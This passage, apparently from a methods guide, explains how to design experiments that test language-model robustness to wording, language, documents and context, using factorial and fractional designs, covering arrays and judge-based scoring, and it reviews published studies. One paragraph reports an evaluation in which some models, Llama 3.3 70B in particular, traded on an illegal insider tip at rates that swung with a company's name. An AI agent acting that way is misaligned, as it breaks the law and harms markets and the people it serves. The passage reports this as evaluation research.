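Many assistants search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the prompt. O'Brien suggests adding distractors, which may be irrelevant, relevant only in another setting, or recognisable as distractors only through reasoning. Adding an irrelevant document meets the invariance requirement, but removing the only document that contains the answer does not, because the right reply may then be "I don't know". If two documents contradict each other, the tester has to decide in advance which one is authoritative, or there is no correct answer to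 score against.

A tool such as web search might be absent, working or returning errors. The chlorine warning should appear at all three levels, but the right answer to a question about today's weather depends on whether the search works.

### Choosing which factors to test

O'Brien, a former chief evaluator at the US Army Evaluation Center, wrote her catalogue for military testing. She starts from a diagram of the system and treats every component and connection as a possible source of factors. The catalogue covers users, tasks, documents, the system and its answers, including easily overlooked conditions such as the user's workload or a footnote that interrupts a sentence in a scanned page. Some entries under answers, such as whether the reply is correct or consistent, are responses, not factors, in the terminology used here. In unscripted sessions, where testers can't set the levels, O'Brien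 has them record which levels occurred.

She acknowledges that even a simple system soon has more factors than anyone can test. She advises choosing factors according to operating conditions, stakeholders' needs and resources, which leaves most of the selection to the tester's judgement.

Li and colleagues use a narrower rule. They look for realistic factors that an experimenter can change separately, and sort them into content, format and tone. They avoid factors that depend on another factor, such as how confidently a user states a mistaken belief, which can vary only if the user states one. In a pilot study, they applied seven changes, one at a time, to 949 diagnostic questions from the exam benchmark MedQA. GPT-4.1-mini answered 59.9% of the unchanged questions correctly.

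| Change to the question | Answers that switched between right and wrong | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove test results and vital signs | 14.6% | 51.3% |
| Remove symptom history | 27.3% | 38.0% |
| Add a belief contradicting the model's original answer | 31.6% | 49.2% |
| Show multiple-choice options | 28.3% | 82.1% |
| Ask whether a suggested answer is right | 22.3% | 76.4% |
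| Add urgency and anxiety | 13.6% | 58.7% |
| Use the first person | 15.2% | 59.6% |

Only some of these changes test robustness. Removing symptoms or test results breaks the invariance requirement, since a good doctor would also be less sure with less information. Showing the options leaves the right diagnosis unchanged but makes the question easier. Adding the user's belief is also an imperfect test, because when the model's original answer was wrong, a user who doubted it was giving the model a useful hint.

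The results for tone are weak evidence of an effect. With the first-person version, the figures imply that about 7.8% of answers went from right to wrong and 7.5% from wrong to right, which is consistent with random variation. The model ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers would have switched even if the question had stayed the same. To measure the effect of tone, the experimenter needs the switching rate for repeated runs of the unchanged question.

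The pilot also showed that some candidate factors were hard to isolate or had little effect, which helped in deciding which ones to keep. Favouring strong factors is sensible when looking for weaknesses, but the average effect of the factors kept then overstates the model's sensitivity to ordinary variation.

The main study used 2,697 real questions from patients on an online consultation site. Li and colleagues compared five models' answers to each original with their answers to a neutral rewrite, which removed irrelevant details, emotion and the first person, and ended with one question. Each model answered each version five times. Three stronger models supplied the reference lists of plausible, highly likely and safety-critical diagnoses, and a diagnosis was listed if at least two of the three included it.

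| Original → neutral version | Diagnoses per reply | Share of diagnoses that were plausible | Highly likely diagnoses covered | Safety-critical diagnoses covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.5 → 3.8 | 84% → 87% | 64% → 51% | 33% → 27% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.5 → 3.4 | 78% → 88% | 74% → 51% | 44% → 25% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 4.6 → 3.6 | 83% → 84% | 68% → 55% | 34% → 29% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4.6 → 3.5 | 84% → 87% | 66% → 50% | 33% → 26% |
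| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.7 → 3.6 | 81% → 83% | 65% → 47% | 27% → 25% |

All five models listed fewer diagnoses for the neutral version. A higher share of those diagnoses were plausible, but the lists included fewer of the dangerous ones that a doctor would want to rule out. An accuracy score alone would not have shown this trade-off. The physicians who had answered the original questions on the site named 2.2 diagnoses on average and covered 17% of the safety-critical ones, so a short list isn't necessarily a bad reply.

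The cause of the shortening is less clear. Every neutral version had to end with "What is the most likely diagnosis?", and the rewriting instructions ruled out asking for a list. This change of question may explain much of the shortening, because a patient who asks what could be wrong invites several answers, while the neutral question invites one. In partial rewrites, neutralising only the content changed little, while neutralising the format or the tone changed more, which is consistent with this explanation. Ending a neutral case description with the patient's own question would separate the effect of the question from that of the neutral description.

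The reference lists are also incomplete. Two clinicians reviewed 50 questions, and for ten of the questions both added at least one missing safety-critical diagnosis. The coverage figures are therefore more useful for comparing the two versions than for measuring medical quality.

### When the scoring creates or hides an effect

A model can give the same correct answer to two phrasings and still get different scores. One common benchmark metric counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets half credit when the reference answer is "50 years". A template that leads a model to write numbers as words therefore appears to make the model less knowledgeable.

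Hua and colleagues measured how much of the reported sensitivity to phrasing comes from the scoring method. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each and compared conventional scoring with a judge, a language model that checked whether the reply matched the reference answer. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, conventional scoring compared the probabilities the tested model assigned to the options. Under this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was about half a percentage point.

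They also measured whether the templates ranked the models in the same order, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings. For the same four models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 with conventional scoring to 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50, so the rankings still depended heavily on the template. Conventional scoring did not lower the correlation on the mathematics benchmark, where the scorer recognises equivalent expressions and the correlation was 0.96 with both methods.

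Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. Two templates could each produce correct answers to half of the questions, but to different halves. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. The twelve answers were all correct or all incorrect for 73% of the questions across all six benchmarks, but for only 52% on GPQA. The results therefore support the claim that conventional scoring exaggerated the changes in average accuracy, but they do not show that wording hardly matters to a person who asks one question.

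Judges also make errors. Hua and colleagues measured agreement between their judge and the annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.98 on ARC-Challenge and GPQA but 0.67 on questions about stories, where the annotators also disagreed with one another. The choice of judge affected one estimate of sensitivity, as the standard deviation of Gemini's accuracy on ARC-Challenge across templates was 2 points with Gemini as the judge and half a point with GPT-4o-mini.

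Suppose a judge recognises a share s of the real warnings and wrongly credits a share f of the replies without one. If the true warning rate is p, the judge reports

observed rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Let s be the share of replies with the warning in which the judge recognises it, and f the share of replies without the warning in which the judge wrongly finds one. If s and f are the same in two languages, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by s − f, so the judge's errors make the gap look smaller but cannot create one. Errors that differ between languages can create a gap or hide one. In an invented example, the true rate is 80% in both English and Portuguese, and the judge never finds a warning that isn't there. If it recognises 98% of the English warnings but only 85% of the Portuguese ones, the measured rates are 78% and 68%. If the true rates are instead 90% and 75%, and the judge's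 only error is to mistake vague advice to "be careful" for the warning in 60% of the Portuguese replies that lack it, the measured rate is 90% in both languages.

People need to check a sample of the judge's decisions at every level of a factor, since the judge may agree with them well overall but poorly in one language. For tasks that call for judgement, such as summarisation, O'Brien suggests a jury of human experts.

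### Comparing free text without a reference answer

For many questions there is no reference answer to match, only a range of acceptable replies. *Distribution-based perturbation analysis*, the method of Rauba and colleagues, tests whether replies to two prompts differ by more than replies to the same prompt do. It works as follows:

1. Collect k replies to the original prompt and k to the changed one.
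2. Convert every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the similarity of two replies by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.
3. Form two sets of similarities. P₀ compares the original replies with one another, and P₁ compares each original reply with each reply to the changed prompt. With k = 20, P₀ has 190 values and P₁ has 400.
4. Measure how far the two sets differ.
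5. Pool all 2k replies, divide them at random into two groups of k, and repeat steps 3 and 4. Do this many times.

The measure in step 4 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

ω = ½·KL(P₀‖M) + ½·KL(P₁‖M)

M is the average of the two distributions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The value of ω is zero if P₀ and P₁ are identical, and it has a fixed upper limit.

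If the change to the prompt made no difference, the real grouping would be no more unusual than a random one. If c of B random groupings give an ω at least as large as the real grouping does, the p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B). For example, if c is 12 and B is 999, p = 0.013.

The method shuffles the replies rather than the similarities, because each reply contributes to many similarities and so makes them correlated. An earlier version, *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), described shuffling the similarities, but the 2025 paper explains that this does not guarantee a valid test.

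Rauba and colleagues tried the method on a healthcare question preceded by instructions such as "Act as a doctor". None of the medical roles changed GPT-4's replies significantly, but "comedian" did, with an ω of 0.32. The medical roles still had ω values of 0.20 to 0.25, so an ω of 0.2 does not by itself indicate an effect.

An experimenter who tests many phrasings will get some significant results by chance. The usual correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which for twelve phrasings lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.004. With 199 random groupings of the replies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, so no phrasing can pass. Using more groupings solves this problem and takes little extra compute, because they reuse the same replies.

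A significant result means that the replies changed, but they may not have got worse. A non-significant result may only mean that there were too few replies to detect a change. Results also depend on the embedding model. For the cardiovascular test, Rauba and colleagues report in their poster how well the p-values separated changes that should matter from changes that should not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mistral 7B scored 0.65, Phi-3 mini 0.56 and MagicPrompt, a small model for writing image prompts, 0.43. These low scores are hard to interpret, because the replies may have depended little on the patient's cholesterol, or the test may have been too weak to detect that they did.

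For the bleach question, counting warnings is still the better measure, because two long replies that differ only in one sentence about chlorine gas may have nearly identical embeddings, even though only one warns the user about the gas.

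## How many combinations of factors have to be run?

The invented comparison of two system prompts had four factors with two levels each, so a full factorial design needed only 16 combinations. Ten factors with three levels each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and running 40 base items through all of them would take about 2.4 million replies. Even with two levels each, ten factors have 1,024 combinations. With this many factors, an experimenter usually has to leave out most of the combinations, and which ones they run determines which effects they can measure.

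### Changing one factor at a time

A common plan is to start from a baseline and change one factor in each test. With four two-level factors, this gives five settings instead of the sixteen in a full factorial, but it needs more runs to estimate the main effects with the same precision. A full factorial with one run per setting uses all sixteen runs to estimate each main effect, comparing eight runs at one level with eight at the other. Matching that precision one factor at a time takes eight runs at each of the five settings, for a total of 40, or 2.5 times as many. For three factors, the teaching website Statistics By Jim gives the corresponding figures as 16 runs for one factor at a time and 8 for the full factorial. With ten factors, the ratio is 5.5.

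The plan also can't reveal interactions, because it never changes two factors together. In the two-prompt example, a company using prompt A might take formal English in an early turn as its baseline, where the warning rate is 96%. Switching only the prompt lowers the rate to 84%, so the company would reject prompt B, even though B is better on average and much better in Swahili. Li and colleagues' pilot study also made one change at a time, so it couldn't show whether an anxious tone matters more when the symptom history is missing.

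Changing one factor at a time is still a reasonable way to find the cause of a known failure when the effects are large compared with random error and the tester cares about only one baseline.

### Fractional designs and aliasing

A fractional factorial design changes several factors together but runs only some of the combinations. A half fraction of four two-level factors has eight cells instead of sixteen, and a quarter fraction has four. Leaving out cells causes *aliasing*, which means that some effects vary together in the chosen cells and cannot be estimated separately.

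Suppose that wording and language also interact in the two-prompt example, with a coefficient of +0.05. (The constant is 0.68 here instead of 0.70, which keeps every probability below 100%.)

y = 0.68 + 0.02x − 0.06z₁ − 0.10z₂ − 0.04z₃ + 0.08x·z₂ + 0.05z₁·z₂

As before, x is the prompt, z₁ the wording, z₂ the language and z₃ the turn. Colloquial wording now costs 22 points in English but only 2 in Swahili. To save runs, the company tests only the cells in which z₃ = z₁·z₂:

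| Wording | Language | Turn | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | English | Late | 91% | 79% |
| Colloquial | English | Early | 77% | 65% |
| Formal | Swahili | Early | 53% | 73% |
| Colloquial | Swahili | Late | 43% | 63% |

The late cells average 69% and the early ones 67%, so a long conversation seems to help slightly. In fact it lowers the warning rate by 8 points in every condition. The column of values for z₃ is identical to the column for z₁·z₂, and the analysis can only estimate the sum of their coefficients:

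−0.04 + 0.05 = +0.01

Running more replicates would only estimate the wrong number more precisely. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* describes the same case, in which the designer sets a third factor equal to the product of the first two and so cannot estimate its main effect separately from their interaction. The error can be much larger. In a worked example from the software company Stat-Ease, *What’s Behind Aliasing in Fractional-Factorial Designs*, a factor with a true effect of −1 appears to have an effect of −22.5, because it is aliased with an interaction effect of −21.5.

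Running the other half can separate the two effects. In the remaining eight cells z₃ = −z₁·z₂, so the estimated coefficient is −0.04 − 0.05 = −0.09. The average of this and the first half's estimate, +0.01, is the true turn effect, −0.04, and half of their difference is the interaction, 0.05. NIST recommends this step when an experimenter with eight runs on four factors becomes interested in particular two-factor interactions. A company can therefore start with a small experiment and extend it only if the first results are ambiguous.

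The company could instead choose a different fraction from the start. If it sets z₃ = x·z₁·z₂, each main effect is aliased only with a three-factor interaction, and the estimated turn effect is −0.04, which is correct. But the two-factor interactions are now aliased in pairs, including wording-by-language with prompt-by-turn. The turn slope is −0.04 under both prompts, but the company could read the 0.05 as evidence that it is −0.09 under A and +0.01 under B, and wrongly conclude that B had solved a problem with long conversations.

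The first fraction is therefore better for choosing a robust prompt. It gets the turn effect wrong, but it correctly estimates the language slope as −0.18 under prompt A and −0.02 under prompt B. This fraction is a small crossed array, since both prompts run under the same four noise settings.

### Crossed and combined arrays

An effect is *clear* if it is not aliased with any other main effect or two-factor interaction. Georgia Tech gives a general theorem that every two-factor interaction between a control factor and a noise factor is clear in a crossed array, even when the control and noise parts are both fractions. A *combined array* can be smaller because it does not have to pair every chosen control setting with every chosen noise setting, but the designer has to check which effects are clear.

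The comparison is simplest with three control factors (A, B and C) and two noise factors (a and b). The full crossed array has 8 × 4 = 32 cells. A 16-run combined array contains only the cells in which the product of all five coded levels is +1. The table also includes three ways to run three control and three noise factors in 16 runs instead of 64.

| Design | Runs | Clear effects |
|---|---|---|
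| Full crossed array, 3 control and 2 noise factors | 32 | All main effects and two-factor interactions |
| Combined array, 3 control and 2 noise factors | 16 | All main effects and two-factor interactions |
| Crossed array of two half fractions, 3 and 3 | 16 | All nine control-by-noise interactions, no main effects |
| Combined array, 3 and 3, first version | 16 | All six main effects, no two-factor interactions |
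| Combined array, 3 and 3, second version | 16 | Three control main effects, six control-by-noise interactions |

With five factors, the combined array estimates every main effect and two-factor interaction in 16 runs instead of 32, but it has to assume that interactions of three or more factors are negligible, whereas the 32-run design can estimate them separately. Estimating one constant, five main effects and ten two-factor interactions uses all sixteen cells, which leaves none to test the assumption. The interaction A·B·a is aliased with C·b. The layer-growth equation contained a term like A·B·a, in which two control factors together changed the effect of a noise factor. In the combined array, such a term would look like evidence that factor C protects against noise factor b.

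The combined array is also harder to interpret without fitting a statistical model. Each control setting is tested under only two of the four noise settings. One system prompt might receive formal English and colloquial Portuguese questions while another receives colloquial English and formal Portuguese, so their average warning rates cannot be compared directly. Georgia Tech therefore describes crossed arrays as easier to use and interpret.

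For six factors, Georgia Tech advises against the first combined version because robust design depends on control-by-noise interactions, and this version leaves none of them clear. It does keep all the main effects clear, which is usually an advantage in a fractional design. The second version suits an experimenter who also wants to know which control settings raise the average.

A design needs at least as many runs as the model has coefficients to estimate. Aoki and Noro (2022), in *Use of indicator functions to enumerate cross-array designs without direct product structure*, looked for a smaller alternative to a widely used 32-run crossed array for six control and three noise factors. A model with a constant, nine main effects and eighteen control-by-noise interactions has 28 coefficients, so no 24-run design can estimate them all. They found 24-run designs that keep some of the balance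 of the larger one, but the experimenter cannot estimate all the interactions with them. The 32-run array also has a limitation, because it sets three of the control factors equal to products of the other three and so requires the assumption that control factors do not interact with one another.

With ten two-level factors, 128 runs are enough to separate all the main effects and two-factor interactions from one another, if interactions among three or more factors are negligible on the scale chosen for the response.

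### A nine-run array for model decisions

Full designs are even larger when factors have three levels. Four such factors have 81 combinations, but Taguchi's L9 array covers the four factors in nine runs. In those runs, each level of one factor appears with each level of every other factor exactly once.

In a 2026 Zenodo preprint, Fatahi used this array to test how stable a language model's decisions were when four factors in the decision pipeline changed. One dataset contained 50 governance decisions derived from statutory rules, and the other contained 50 loosely described ethical scenarios. Fatahi gave each decision a stability score across the nine trials and used the AUROC to test whether stable verdicts were more often correct. The AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher stability score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better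 than chance.

The AUROC was 0.70 for the structured decisions and 0.43 for the ethical scenarios. The model's own confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.50 on both. Repeating the same input at a higher temperature produced the same verdict every time for all 100 decisions, so only changes to the factors revealed any instability. This is a good reason to vary conditions instead of only repeating runs.

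Fatahi's broader claim is that stability can indicate correctness only if the inputs are structured. The evidence is weak because, as Fatahi acknowledges, the datasets differ in subject and construction as well as in structure. They are also small. Even if a dataset's 50 verdicts were evenly split between right and wrong, the AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.08, so 0.43 is compatible with chance. To isolate the effect of structure, a follow-up experiment compared structured and unstructured versions of 25 scenarios. Structure made the verdicts more stable, but the AUROC fell from 0.44 to 0.34, a change that was not statistically significant. Fatahi concludes that the structure must also encode domain knowledge, but this conclusion again relies on comparing the two datasets.

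The array limits what the study can show about causes. Nine runs are enough to estimate only nine coefficients, and the constant and the four main effects use all of them, because each three-level factor needs two. An interaction between two three-level factors would need four more. If two pipeline factors interact, the L9 analysis therefore confuses their interaction with the effects of the other two factors, and without replicates it has no estimate of random error either. Fatahi uses the array to identify which factor makes each decision unstable, but this is reliable only if the factors do not interact. A second experiment could run every combination of the two or three factors that appear most important to check whether they interact.

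Fatahi also compared three models with about seven billion parameters each, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Their stability profiles had an intraclass correlation of 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical profiles. A company that changes its model will therefore probably need to repeat the experiment.

### Base items, blocks and sample size

Each cell should contain the same base items. Otherwise, a cell can have a low warning rate because its questions were harder. Suppose that the warning rate varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, and each cell has 50 questions. If two cells use different questions, this variation alone gives the difference between their averages a standard error of 6 points. If they use the same questions, the difficulty cancels out, leaving only the variation in how much the change in conditions shifts each question's warning rate.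 If those shifts have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is 1.4 points.

*Blocking* applies the same idea to time. The experimenter divides the work into batches and runs one complete set of cells in each, in random order. If the provider updates the model between batches, the update shifts all the cells in a batch together and does not distort the comparison between cells.

When a complete set is too large for one batch, the experimenter can split it so that the difference between batches is aliased with an interaction of little interest. For example, the sixteen cells of the two-prompt design can go into two batches according to whether x·z₁·z₂·z₃ is +1 or −1. A uniform shift between the batches then affects only the estimate of the four-factor interaction. Running only one batch gives a half fraction. *Fractional factorial designs*, an online textbook chapter, constructs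 the leaf-spring experiment this way. The experiment's five two-level factors have 32 combinations, but the engineers had enough material for only sixteen, so they ran one of the two batches.

The number of replies depends on the size of the effect the experimenter wants to detect. For a two-level factor in a balanced design, with an average rate p and a true difference d between the levels, the total needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level is approximately

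N ≈ 31.4·p(1 − p)/d²

With p = 0.7, detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 660 replies in total, and detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 2,640. These totals don't depend on the number of cells. To detect the 10-point difference, an experimenter could collect about 41 replies in each of sixteen cells or 82 in each of eight, and both designs would estimate the main effects with the same precision.

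Fractions therefore save less in language-model testing than in a factory, where each new combination may require resetting a machine. A model's developer can combine system prompts, conversation histories and user messages automatically. The sixteen cells of the two-prompt design need only four versions of each question, two wordings in each of two languages. Running all sixteen takes little more effort than running eight with twice as many replies each, and it avoids the aliasing. Fractions become worthwhile when even one reply per cell would exceed the budget, or when a person must write or check each combination.

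Detecting an interaction takes more data than detecting a main effect of the same size. It takes about 2,640 replies to detect that the gap between English and Swahili is 10 points wider under one prompt than under another, four times as many as for a 10-point main effect. In the original example the gap differs by 32 points between the prompts, so about 260 replies would usually be enough.

The formula treats the replies as independent. If all 660 come from five questions, the experiment measures those five precisely but provides little information about others. Running 41 questions once in every cell takes about the same number of replies and is usually better. If the experimenter also wants a first estimate of random error, two replicates per question and cell are enough. The number of phrasings needed per question is a separate calculation, since it depends on how much phrasings differ.

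### Two experiments from October 2026

The total number of replies doesn't have to be fixed in advance. In the DeepSeek prompt experiment, *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* tested after every batch whether the experiment could stop early. Each batch contained one reply for each of the sixteen combinations of factors, and the plan allowed for eight batches, or 128 replies to one proof exercise. The two factors of interest were whether the role description (such as "you are a statistician") came before or after the problem, and whether the prompt contained mathematical formulas. The balanced design kept the two context factors, prompt length and persona precision, from distorting the measured effects of the factors of interest.

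The experiment used *e-values* because, with an ordinary significance test, each additional look at the data is another chance of a false result. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The analyst calculates one for each batch and multiplies them together. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however often the analyst looks.

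Here the hypothesis was that the two factors' effects were large enough to matter, meaning √(ψ₁² + ψ₂²) was at least 0.5, where ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the factors' coefficients. The product reached about 23 after the fourth batch, so the experiment could have stopped after 64 replies with the conclusion that the effects were too small to matter. Three alternative procedures used the full budget and were still inconclusive. The estimates from all 128 replies were −0.055 for placing the role after the problem and 0.283 for including formulas, with a combined size of 0.288.

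The conclusion that these effects are negligible depends on the coding. The levels are −1 and +1, so including formulas raised the score by 2 × 0.283, or about 0.57 points after the deduction for length. The paper describes its threshold as roughly half a rubric point, the smallest effect a manager would care about. The stopping rule worked as designed, but a coefficient of 0.5 corresponds to a difference of one whole point between the two levels, so the threshold was twice as lenient as its description suggests. A manager who cared about half a point would want to include the formulas, at least for this exercise.

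The second experiment left out combinations. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model that describes itself as a risk-taker also takes more risks. It used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activations while it answers. Directions built from personality descriptions changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons but did not change behaviour in two gambling tasks in any of 40.

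To check that such results didn't depend on one arbitrary choice, they varied three factors: four personas in the system prompt, three bands of layers in which to add the direction, and three ways of constructing the direction, such as different phrasings of the description. A full crossing has 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, of which they ran 20. They tested all four personas with every band at the standard construction (12 combinations) and with the two other constructions at the widest band (8 combinations).

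The sixteen missing conditions combine a non-standard construction with a narrower band, so the experiment can show whether an effect survives a change to either one, but not to both at once. Kocielnik and colleagues state that the grid was not a full crossing and present it as a robustness check rather than a way to isolate causes. A narrower band also contains fewer layers and delivers a smaller total dose, so comparing bands does not separate the effect of position from that of dose.

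They also use an unusual unit of replication, the condition. They read the probabilities of the possible answers directly instead of sampling replies, so repeating a condition would give exactly the same result. They calculated uncertainty across conditions rather than questionnaire items, because disagreement between items shows how consistent the questionnaire is, not how reliably the steering works.

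### Covering arrays

Twelve conditions could have covered every pair of levels in that study. If the personas are numbered 0 to 3, and the bands and constructions 0 to 2, each persona can be run once with each band, using the construction whose number is the remainder when persona + band is divided by 3. This pairs every band with every construction, including the four pairs that the 20 conditions missed.

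This plan is a *covering array*, a design that includes every combination of levels of any two factors at least once. Stronger versions cover every combination for any three or more factors. An orthogonal array, as Aoki and Noro define it, must include all these combinations equally often. Dropping this requirement makes the design much smaller. Ten three-level factors have 59,049 combinations, but fifteen runs can cover every pair of levels. Covering every triple takes at least 27 runs.

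Software testers use covering arrays to look for failures that occur only when certain settings coincide. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* applies a related design, the sequence covering array, to the order of the options in multiple-choice questions, because models sometimes change their answer when the order changes. Four options have 24 possible orders, but two orders, ABCD and DCBA, are enough to place every option both before and after every other.

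The four factors of the two-prompt example need five runs. With the probabilities from the equation that includes the wording-by-language interaction, they are:

| Prompt | Wording | Language | Turn | Warning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Formal | English | Early | 99% |
| A | Colloquial | Swahili | Late | 43% |
| B | Formal | Swahili | Late | 65% |
| B | Colloquial | English | Late | 57% |
| B | Colloquial | Swahili | Early | 71% |

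If a software fault removed the warning from every late Swahili conversation, the second and third runs would expose it. One failing reply is enough to establish that the fault exists, so the tester doesn't need an average.

The same five cells give a poor estimate of an effect. The early cells average 85% and the late ones 55%, a difference of 30 points, but the true effect of the turn is 8 points. Much of the gap arises because one of the two early cells is also the only one with formal English under prompt A, the most favourable combination. Fitting an equation with all four main effects corrects for the imbalance but still gives a drop of 25 points because the equation leaves out the interactions.

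A covering array also guarantees only that the tester tries each pair at least once, and one try may not reveal a failure that occurs in only some of a language model's replies. If the warning is missing from 20% of replies in a cell, a single run will miss the problem four times out of five, and the tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

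## What have experiments found about phrasing, language and context?

Published experiments disagree about whether wording still has much effect on current models. Studies from before 2025 found that paraphrasing or reformatting a prompt could change a model's accuracy and its rank among other models. Some newer experiments also find large effects, while others find almost none.

### Experiments in which wording mattered

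In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite benchmark questions in two ways. The lexical version replaces words with synonyms. The syntactic version keeps the words but rearranges the sentence, for example from active to passive. They gave the original questions and both rewrites to 23 models at temperature 0. No rewrite combined the two changes, so the experiment changed one factor at a time.

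On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many school and university subjects, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, and changing the syntax lowered it by 1.6. These figures are based on 15,858 questions, and the drop from synonyms was highly significant for 22 of the 23 models. On SQuAD, where the model finds the answer in a Wikipedia passage, the word-overlap score fell by 3.4 points with synonyms and 2.7 with new syntax. On AMEGA, a set of clinical questions marked out of 50, scores fell by 1.25 marks with synonyms and 0.54 with new syntax.

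Chance can't explain the MMLU result, but poor rewriting may explain part of it. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which approach expresses Maslow's idea that some motives are more important to survival than others. The lexical version changes the right answer, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities", and another option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". Both original terms name psychological theories, so a psychology student would also find the question harder without them. The rewriting model had instructions to leave technical terms alone but evidently did not always follow them. Although the right option is still D, such rewrites violate the spirit of the invariance requirement because they make the task harder.

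The scores of individual models show two more things about the MMLU result:

| Model | Original accuracy | Drop with synonyms | Drop with new syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.7% | 0.9 points | 0.1 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 points | 1.9 points |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 69.9% | 7.8 points | 2.0 points |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.6% | 10.2 points | 2.2 points |
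| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.7% | 8.3 points | 1.6 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 80.0% | 9.3 points | 1.8 points |

Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost more points on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of model size) and concluded that size does not guarantee robustness. But guessing gives 25% on a test with four options, and the smallest Llama model was already at that level, so its score could hardly fall. Qwen3 235B was more robust than Qwen3 4B when the loss is measured as a share of the margin above guessing, losing 16% compared with 24%. Larger models also lost fewer points on SQuAD and AMEGA.

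The paper also describes leaderboards as brittle. It measures this with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings by counting the pairs of models that change places. The 23 models form 253 pairs. On MMLU, the τ values of 0.98 and 0.99 mean that one to three pairs changed places. The lowest value on the other benchmarks, 0.87, means that about 16 did. SQuAD had only 1,000 questions, and several models scored within a point or two of one another, so some of those changes would probably occur with any new sample of questions.

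An insider-trading scenario produced much larger effects. Seven models played a trading agent whose company was close to bankruptcy and who received an illegal tip about a merger. The experimenters wrote 36 variants of the scenario with different names, wording or punctuation, and ran each one 300 times. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to trade on the tip. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of trading on it differed by as much as 88.7 percentage points between variants. Changing only the company's name from "Meridian Partners" to "Phoenix Asset Management" raised its rate from 43.0% to 88.3%. With 300 runs for each name, that difference has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points.

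The 88.7 points are the gap between the two most extreme variants, and that gap can grow but not shrink as an experimenter adds more. Some variants were also complete rewrites that changed the names, the phrasing and a few figures at once (a 7% loss became 8%, for example). The company-name result is easier to interpret because only one thing changed, but it comes from a single scenario, so it shows that such an effect can exist, not how common it is.

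### Experiments in which models were stable

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that a model becomes robust on a task once it has mastered it. They ran a full factorial experiment with nine open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and six datasets. The factors were two wordings of the prompt, two or four worked examples, three levels of stray characters (none, a replacement for every space, or random text at both ends) and two temperatures. Each model answered 100 questions from each dataset under all 24 conditions, which required 129,600 replies in total.

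A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer in all 24 conditions. On IMDB, where the task is to decide whether a film review is positive, accuracy was 95% to 97% and the models were robust on 81% to 94% of the reviews. Both figures were much lower on hard science questions. Across all pairs of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness.

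Some of this relationship is unavoidable, because a model that is nearly always right nearly always gives the same answer. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues therefore compared their results with a baseline in which a model of the same accuracy makes its errors independently in each condition. At 97% accuracy, such a model would answer 48% of the questions (0.97²⁴) correctly in all 24 conditions. The real models did much better, but this baseline is easy to beat. An ambiguous review is likely to mislead a model however the prompt is worded, so errors are concentrated in the same few reviews and the others have none.

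Accuracy is also a poor guide to robustness when accuracy is low. The paper includes results from ToRR, a table-reading benchmark that defines robustness by how little a model's score on a question varies. Of fourteen models tested on ToRR's financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy, 4%. It also had the highest robustness, 0.63, because its answers were almost always wrong and so its scores varied little.

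The experiment provides little evidence about ordinary variation in phrasing, since each dataset had only two wordings. It also cannot separate the effect of a condition from random variation between replies, because each condition ran once per question and both temperatures were above zero. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers could pay less attention to robustness because it will improve along with performance. But even on IMDB, between 6% and 19% of the reviews received at least two different answers, a failure rate that would matter for a warning about chlorine gas.

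Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested whether an emotional story changes a model's decisions. They asked eight models to make decisions under explicit rules, such as whether to refinance a mortgage for an applicant with a credit score of 672 when the minimum is 680. One version of the prompt included an emotional story about the applicant's hardship, and the other included a neutral passage of about the same length, for example about a botanical garden. The correct decision in both versions is to refuse.

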